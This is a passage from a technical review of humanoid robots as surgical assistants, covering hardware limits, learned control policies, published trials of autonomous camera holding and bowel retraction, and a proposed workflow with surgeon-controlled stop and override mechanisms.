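The robots also differ in accuracy. The FR3 was precise enough to serve as the reference for calibrating the sensors, and its largest pivot error while the policy was in control was 0.84 mm. A G1 holding an instrument measured by hand is much less accurate, and it stands on legs, even if a harness supports it. The appendix task was also far shorter. The slowest appendix took about half a minute, while freeing the gallbladder took the San Diego surgeon 23 minutes in the faster operation.

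### What the hardware has to deliver

The first requirement is probably a steady pivot. The San Diego team set up or repositioned the robot 12 times over the two operations, and the geometry between arm and trocar changed each time. An autonomous system would have to detect that the pivot had drifted, let go of the tissue safely and wait for people to recalibrate. Yee and colleagues' system handled part of this by stopping if the pivot error exceeded 5 mm. The humanoid would need to measure the error just as reliably for such a rule to work.

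Limited range is a problem because an arm at its limit can't move as commanded. If a policy commands a move of 3 mm to the left and the arm doesn't move, the policy will probably repeat the command, since the camera image hasn't changed. The fourth rabbit is a mild example of the problems limited range can cause, and the G1's arms are much shorter than an adult human's.

The surgeons in Liang and colleagues' survey also complained that the robot lacked strength. If the arm is too weak to stretch tissue, the tip lags behind the commanded position, then jumps when the tissue gives way. A surgeon can anticipate this, but a policy could learn to do so only from recordings in which it happened, and most recordings come from robots strong enough to stretch the tissue.

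Overheating limits how long the robot can work, and the endoscope's images don't show it. Engineers could give the policy the motor temperatures, but it could only respond by pausing the arm to let the motors cool, which is a problem if the arm is holding a bleeding vessel.

Force sensing would help most with dissection. The currents in the G1's motors might give a rough estimate of the tissue's pull, but the estimate would also include friction in the trocar and the forceps' cables. Pooled data won't supply the missing force readings soon. Nelson and colleagues mention them in only one of their 119 datasets, which came from ultrasound scanning.

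The 156 ms delay may matter less for a policy than for a surgeon. Yee and colleagues measured how slowly their robot arms responded and had the policy skip the part of each plan that would already be out of date. A policy can plan around a constant delay this way, but it would still react late to a sudden bleed.

### Can a better policy make up for poor hardware?

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, provide some of the best evidence that it can. They trained a controller in simulation, giving each simulated joint a random error of up to about 3 degrees. The controller followed five points on the instrument in the camera image and learned to correct its movements from them. On a real dVRK, the team compared it with simply replaying a recorded movement, in a task that involved placing a peg on a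 stick. They then shifted the whole task sideways and counted successes in 20 attempts:

| Shift | −4 cm | −2 cm | 0 cm | +2 cm | +4 cm | +6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| Replay | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Replay worked perfectly near the original position because the person who recorded the movement had compensated for the robot's errors there. A few centimetres away, the errors were different and replay failed every time. The same would probably happen to a humanoid that replayed a surgeon's movements after someone had repositioned it, while a policy that visually tracks the instrument could adapt.

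GR00T-H offers weaker support. During the suturing tests, instruments wore out and the team had to replace wrist cameras. ACT did worse than in earlier published tests, while GR00T-H still completed a quarter of its attempts. But nobody had tested GR00T-H before these changes, so its performance may have dropped too.

The San Diego operations support this side. The surgeon could rely only on the endoscope's picture, with no sense of touch, so the images must contain enough information to correct most of the robot's errors, at least for a trained surgeon.

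Yan and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that learned skills can be moved onto a humanoid. When they hid two of the five points, success fell from nine attempts in ten to three in ten, and with four hidden the controller failed every time. Smoke, blood and folds of tissue often hide instruments during surgery. Turning the camera by 10 degrees also cut the controller's success rate from 95% to 40%, and ACT's from 95% to 15%. At the largest shift, the controller succeeded barely half the time, which Yan and colleagues attribute partly to the robot nearing the edge of its reach.

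The peg transfer test in San Diego supports the same conclusion. The same group of surgeons used both robots, and they were much slower and made many more mistakes with the humanoid than with the da Vinci Xi. They had only five minutes of practice, and a policy could train for much longer. But if experienced surgeons can't easily compensate for the hardware's limitations, a policy that imitates them starts with the same disadvantage.

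Better policies can probably correct much of the inaccuracy, because a camera can show that a tip is misplaced and a small movement can fix it. But they can't lengthen an arm, cool a motor or undo a cut. On that reasoning, the 10 mm circle error is a less serious obstacle to autonomy than its size suggests, and the short reach and overheating are more serious. Researchers could test this by running Yee and colleagues' policy on a G1 with the same rigid instruments, first on a dead animal, and comparing its performance with that on the FR3s.

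## Camera holding and retraction as early autonomous tasks

Holding a camera or a piece of tissue is less demanding for a humanoid than dissecting around a bile duct. The surgeon stays in command, and the goals are fairly simple, such as keeping the instruments near the center of the camera image or keeping a fold of tissue taut. Many errors, such as a drifting camera or a slipped grasper, are also reversible. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) describes retraction as the most common auxiliary task in surgery and one of the main targets for automation.

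Assistants can still injure patients by pulling hard enough to tear the gallbladder or liver, or by losing the camera view while the surgeon is closing the scissors. A badly trained policy that pulls too hard could also make the main bile duct look like part of the cystic duct. The surgeon, who would still decide where to clip, could then clip the main bile duct by mistake. This is the injury surgeons fear most, and the policy could help cause it without moving an instrument near either duct.

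### What the San Diego team is aiming for

The autonomous assistant the team plans would help communities that can't staff their surgical teams, Michael Yip told UC San Diego. He imagines humanoids and people working side by side in hospitals and in field medicine. The team also thinks the robot could fetch tools and clean the operating room after surgery.

Yip had argued for such assistants a year earlier, according to UC San Diego. Holding an endoscope or ultrasound probe and handing over instruments are common, tiring jobs that occupy surgeons and nurses, and he considers them low-risk. That seems right for handing over instruments but optimistic for holding the endoscope. Hospitals can already buy robotic arms that only hold a camera, but Yip argues that nobody can justify a special machine for every such job, so a general-purpose robot makes more sense in the long run.

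In 2025 his group tried a teleoperated G1 on seven hospital procedures, using manikins and practice models. *Humanoids in Hospitals* (Atar, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the operators were clinicians. Its comparison figures for injection and stitching come from other groups' studies.

| Task | Result with the humanoid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing a ventilation bag | 87% of breaths in the target range with one hand, 93% with two | 53%, 80% and 93% for three people |
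| Ultrasound-guided injection | 14 of 20 needles reached the vessel, 5 of them after an adjustment | 90% for experienced doctors, 36% for untrained students |
| Passing a needle through a wound once | 7 of 16 | 86% for a specialised robot |
| First cut of a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe | 3 of 10 long enough, 4 too short, 3 damaged other tissue | None |

The robot did well at repetitive squeezing and badly at cutting and sewing, which fits the idea of starting with the assistant's jobs. But two of its weaknesses would also limit it as an assistant. The G1 can't produce the roughly 44 newtons needed to hold a patient's mouth open while inserting a breathing tube, so a person had to help it pull. Its vibrations also interfered with the sound from a stethoscope.

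One part of this system was automatic. The operator could use a pedal to have software regulate how hard the hand pressed, while still choosing the hand's position. The software estimated the force from the torques in the arm's joints and let the hand give way. This is useful for an ultrasound probe, which has to stay in contact with the skin without digging in.

### A humanoid holds the endoscope

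In February 2026, a team from Johns Hopkins and Nvidia tested camera holding in a procedure on a cadaver. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan et al., 2026) describes how a surgeon with more than 15 years of experience in sinus surgery opened the sphenoid sinus, an air-filled space deep behind the nose, while a G1 held the endoscope.

The team secured the robot's legs and trunk to a chair and fixed a standard rigid endoscope to its right arm. A researcher wearing a mixed-reality headset moved the arm with a handheld controller and talked with the surgeon throughout. The robot had to bring the endoscope to the target, hold the view steady while the surgeon removed tissue, and then move to show what the surgeon had uncovered.

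The surgeon completed the key steps with a stable picture, which was the test's criterion for success. The other main evidence is a half-hour interview with the surgeon afterwards. Cho and colleagues give no measurements of force, shake or duration, and they didn't run the same procedure with a human assistant. The surgeon found the performance better than expected but "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant's.

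The most serious failure was that the endoscope pressed too hard on surrounding structures, which would have been risky in a living patient. The surgeon noticed this from distortions in the picture. The operator couldn't feel the contact, and Cho and colleagues can't tell whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience caused the problem. The San Diego group's force-regulating mode might have helped, although a scope in a narrow passage can press on tissue along its whole length.

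The robot also held the endoscope in the centre of the nasal passage, where it got in the way of the surgeon's instruments. A human assistant usually keeps it at the edge to leave room for them. Cho and colleagues suspect that the mount and the robot's position caused the problem, and think some of it may remain because a humanoid can't shift around as flexibly as a person.

The team writes that the operator handled the "cognitive demands" of the job. The operator had to recognise the anatomy, anticipate what the surgeon would need to see next and respond to spoken directions. Following these directions took work because surgeons give them relative to the patient, and the surgeon and operator had to agree on a common language in practice sessions. The team chose teleoperation to test whether the robot was physically capable of the job before anyone wrote software to replace the operator's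 judgment.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a humanoid can meet the physical demands of surgical assistance. Their test on one cadaver is reasonable first evidence for reach and steadiness, but not for force, since the robot pressed too hard. The surgeon didn't think it would be very hard to teach the robot to move the endoscope by itself. Above all, the surgeon wanted a controlled way to abort, with a warning before any fault.

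### A policy that holds the bowel

Other robots already do some of this work without an operator. The Hong Kong system held tissue aside in a live pig. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues in Dresden have since published a retraction policy with far more trials, in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026). They trained the policy to help a surgeon working on the small bowel.

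The surgeon touches a spot on the bowel with an instrument. The robot grasps the bowel there, waits until the surgeon has grasped the other end, then pulls until the segment is straight and keeps it taut. The policy receives only the endoscope's two images and outputs a series of small movements of the instrument tip, plus a command to open or close the jaws.

The job has five phases: idle, approach and grasp, hold, retract, and maintain tension. The policy has a separate set of outputs for each, called an expert, and a classifier that estimates which phase the operation is in. The movement is a weighted average:

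movement = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*₅*m*₅

Here *p* is the estimated probability of each phase and *m* is the movement its expert proposes. Suppose the classifier gives a 90% chance of "hold", whose expert proposes no movement, and a 10% chance of "retract", whose expert proposes 5 mm. The tip then moves 0.5 mm. So when the classifier is uncertain, the robot moves slightly instead of stopping, which may be wrong if the surgeon hasn't taken hold yet.

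After training on 120 demonstrations on artificial bowel, the policy completed the task in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the same type of model without the experts. Two larger vision-language-action models never succeeded, and one often began pulling before it had a grip. With dim light, partly hidden bowel, new grasping points or a slightly different camera angle, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on excised pig bowel, which it had never seen in training. After the team added 50 demonstrations from varied camera angles, the policy succeeded in 18 of 22 attempts from new viewpoints. Handling new viewpoints matters for a humanoid because its camera would rarely be in exactly the same place twice.

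Two medical students and a surgical resident judged success from the final image, looking for bowel held by both graspers with enough tension. An attempt that damaged the bowel with a brief pull would still have counted as a success if the final image met those criteria. In two of the three failures on excised tissue, the robot grabbed two loops of bowel at once and completed the retraction anyway, so the surgeon would have to notice the error.

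Mazza and colleagues also ran the policy in live pigs but report only examples, with no success rate. Some grasps failed because the policy misjudged depth.

### Keeping the camera on the work

Surgeons don't always want to look at whatever is moving, so a camera that automatically follows the instruments works poorly. Two groups therefore tried to teach software when to move the camera.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, analysed videos of 109 gallbladder removals and sorted the camera movements into 12 recurring strategies, such as re-centring on a tool or backing away from smoke. They then trained a vision-language model to choose a direction from the current image. Ten times a second, the model outputs −1, 0 or +1 for each of three axes (left–right, up–down and in–out). A conventional controller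 works out how far to move the camera, keeps the pivot point still and enforces speed limits. The surgeon can correct the view by voice.

In nine trials on silicone and excised pig tissue, the instrument tip was on average 89 pixels from its ideal place in the picture when the robot held the camera, 35% less than the 137 pixels when a junior surgeon held it. The picture also shook 62% less. The comparison slightly favours the robot because the surgeon could give it spoken corrections, and those trials count as part of its performance. The robot took about 7.7 seconds to centre a new target. People were faster because they could anticipate the surgeon's next movement.

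When the lens is badly fogged or dirty, the system withdraws the camera, a person cleans it, and the system puts it back. This interruption takes about 25 seconds and is sensible between steps but alarming during a cut.

The camera system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* went further, into live pigs. Its software recognises the phase of the operation and what each instrument is doing to which tissue. Eye-tracking of surgeons had shown that their attention depends on this combination. They watch a clip closing on a vessel closely, for example, but pay little attention to a grasper that is only holding tissue. The software estimates where the surgeon is looking and compares the value of moving the camera with that of waiting:

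value = improvement in view × trend − cost of moving

The trend term is small if the surgeon's attention is about to return to the centre anyway. Suppose waiting has a value of zero, the improvement is 0.5 and the penalty for moving is 0.1. With a trend of 0.8, moving has a value of 0.3, so the camera moves. With a trend of 0.1, the value is −0.05, so the camera stays.

Surgeons removed one kidney from each of two pigs with this system. With a surgeon who had 27 years' experience, it ran without intervention 90.8% of the time, and people intervened only to wipe the lens. With a surgeon who had five years' experience, it ran without intervention 76.6% of the time, and people took control four times. In one case, the software misclassified swollen bowel as fatty tissue and a holding movement as dissection. It moved the camera, which touched the bowel and got dirty. The team found no injury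 caused by the camera, but the error occurred when the operation was already going badly and the surgeon especially needed a clear view.

For comparison, a human assistant held the camera while the team removed the second pig's other kidney, which took 21.0 minutes. The team reports 25.8 minutes with the robot, but that is the average of 16.2 minutes for the first pig and 35.4 for the second. Comparing the two operations on the second pig (21.0 and 35.4 minutes) is fairer, although complications account for some of that difference.

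The team also simulated a gallbladder removal on a model, in three stages: lifting the liver, dissecting the gallbladder's bed and isolating the cystic duct. The same surgeon worked five times with the robot and five times with each of three human assistants. Runs with the robot took 121.6 seconds on average, compared with 110.2 with an expert assistant who had often worked with this surgeon. The robot was faster than the other two assistants, a trained robotics researcher and a novice, and its picture was steadier than that of any of the three. It needed fewer than one manual correction per run on average.

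The team places the robot between a general and an expert assistant. The 11-second gap between the robot and the expert could easily be chance, because each did only five runs and times varied by about 30 seconds. The "general" assistant was an engineer, so beating that person doesn't show that the robot is better than an ordinary surgical trainee.

In a further test, the team ran the same software on a surgical robot with a mechanical pivot and a larger reach, and asked operators to make bigger movements. Average time fell from 122.6 to 101.4 seconds, even though this robot took 167 ms to respond instead of 113 ms. The G1's delay of 156 ms may therefore be acceptable for holding a camera, but its short reach would probably cause problems.

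### A surgeon on one humanoid, a policy on the other

Nobody seems to have published a report of an operation in which a surgeon teleoperates one humanoid while a policy controls another. The second humanoid in San Diego helped only briefly. But the systems above suggest how such an operation could work.

In one possible arrangement, the surgeon teleoperates the first humanoid to dissect the hepatocystic triangle. The second humanoid holds the endoscope in one hand and a grasper in the other, and a person at the bedside handles clips, suction and lens cleaning.

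1. The surgeon touches the neck of the gallbladder and presses a pedal to ask for retraction there.
2. The policy moves the grasper to that spot, closes it and waits.
3. The surgeon checks the grip and presses again. The policy pulls until the tissue is taut or it reaches a preset limit.
4. The surgeon dissects. The camera keeps the work in view but ignores brief movements to the side.
5. If the tissue slips, the policy stops pulling and alerts the surgeon, who chooses whether it should try again.
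6. The surgeon judges the critical view of safety, and the bedside person places the clips.

The surgeon sets the goals and the policy chooses the movements. The first humanoid would stay at level 0 or 1, depending on the version of the scale. The second would be at level 2, because the surgeon starts each task. Since the two humanoids would be at different levels, a single level for the whole operation would be misleading.

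Autonomous retraction would require more decisions than autonomous camera holding. A camera that only follows instrument tips would take the same path over any tissue. The grasper's path, grip and pulling force would depend on the tissue, and a mistake in any of them could injure the animal. These are surgical decisions, even if small ones. Engineers and surgeons decide the limit on the pulling force beforehand.

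Both the surgeon and the bedside person need a way to stop the second robot, because the surgeon sees the tissue while the bedside person sees arms about to collide or a shaft straining the abdominal wall. Voice commands alone wouldn't be enough, since surgeons in the trials by Zhou and colleagues sometimes had to repeat a command two or three times. That is tolerable for "closer" but not for "stop". A pedal and a bedside button would be safer.

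The grasper's pulling speed matters as much as the stop button. If the surgeon takes one second to react and the robot takes another 0.16 seconds, tissue pulled at 10 mm per second moves almost 12 mm before the pull stops. At 2 mm per second, it moves 2.3 mm.

The effect of "stop" also has to be clear. Freezing is usually right for the camera, but a frozen grasper keeps pulling, and one that suddenly lets go may drop tissue onto the surgeon's instruments. A reasonable default for the grasper would be to freeze, ease the tension slightly and release only on command. The San Diego team held the instruments still during its pauses, which is the first of these steps.

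People also need to be able to take control and hand it back. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) shows a live procedure that alternated between automatic tracking and a person moving the camera by its handle. For retraction, a person could set the tension and then let the robot hold it. *SimRetract* (2026) trains a robot arm to take a retractor from a person's hand in open surgery with as little disturbance as possible. Its simulator doesn't model how tissue deforms, so the arm learns the handover but not how hard to pull.

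The software might sometimes have to stop the surgeon. If the camera loses the picture, disconnecting the surgeon's controllers would prevent blind cutting. This would be the first time in the operation that the software overruled a person, but it seems justified when there is no picture at all. If the grasper merely slips, an alert is better because the surgeon may be holding a bleeding vessel. For the same reason, the software should get the surgeon's approval before withdrawing the camera for cleaning.

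The surgeon should also be able to undo any change the policy's pull makes to the anatomy. Before anyone places a clip, the surgeon could make the policy relax its pull to check that the cystic duct and the main bile duct still look like two separate tubes.
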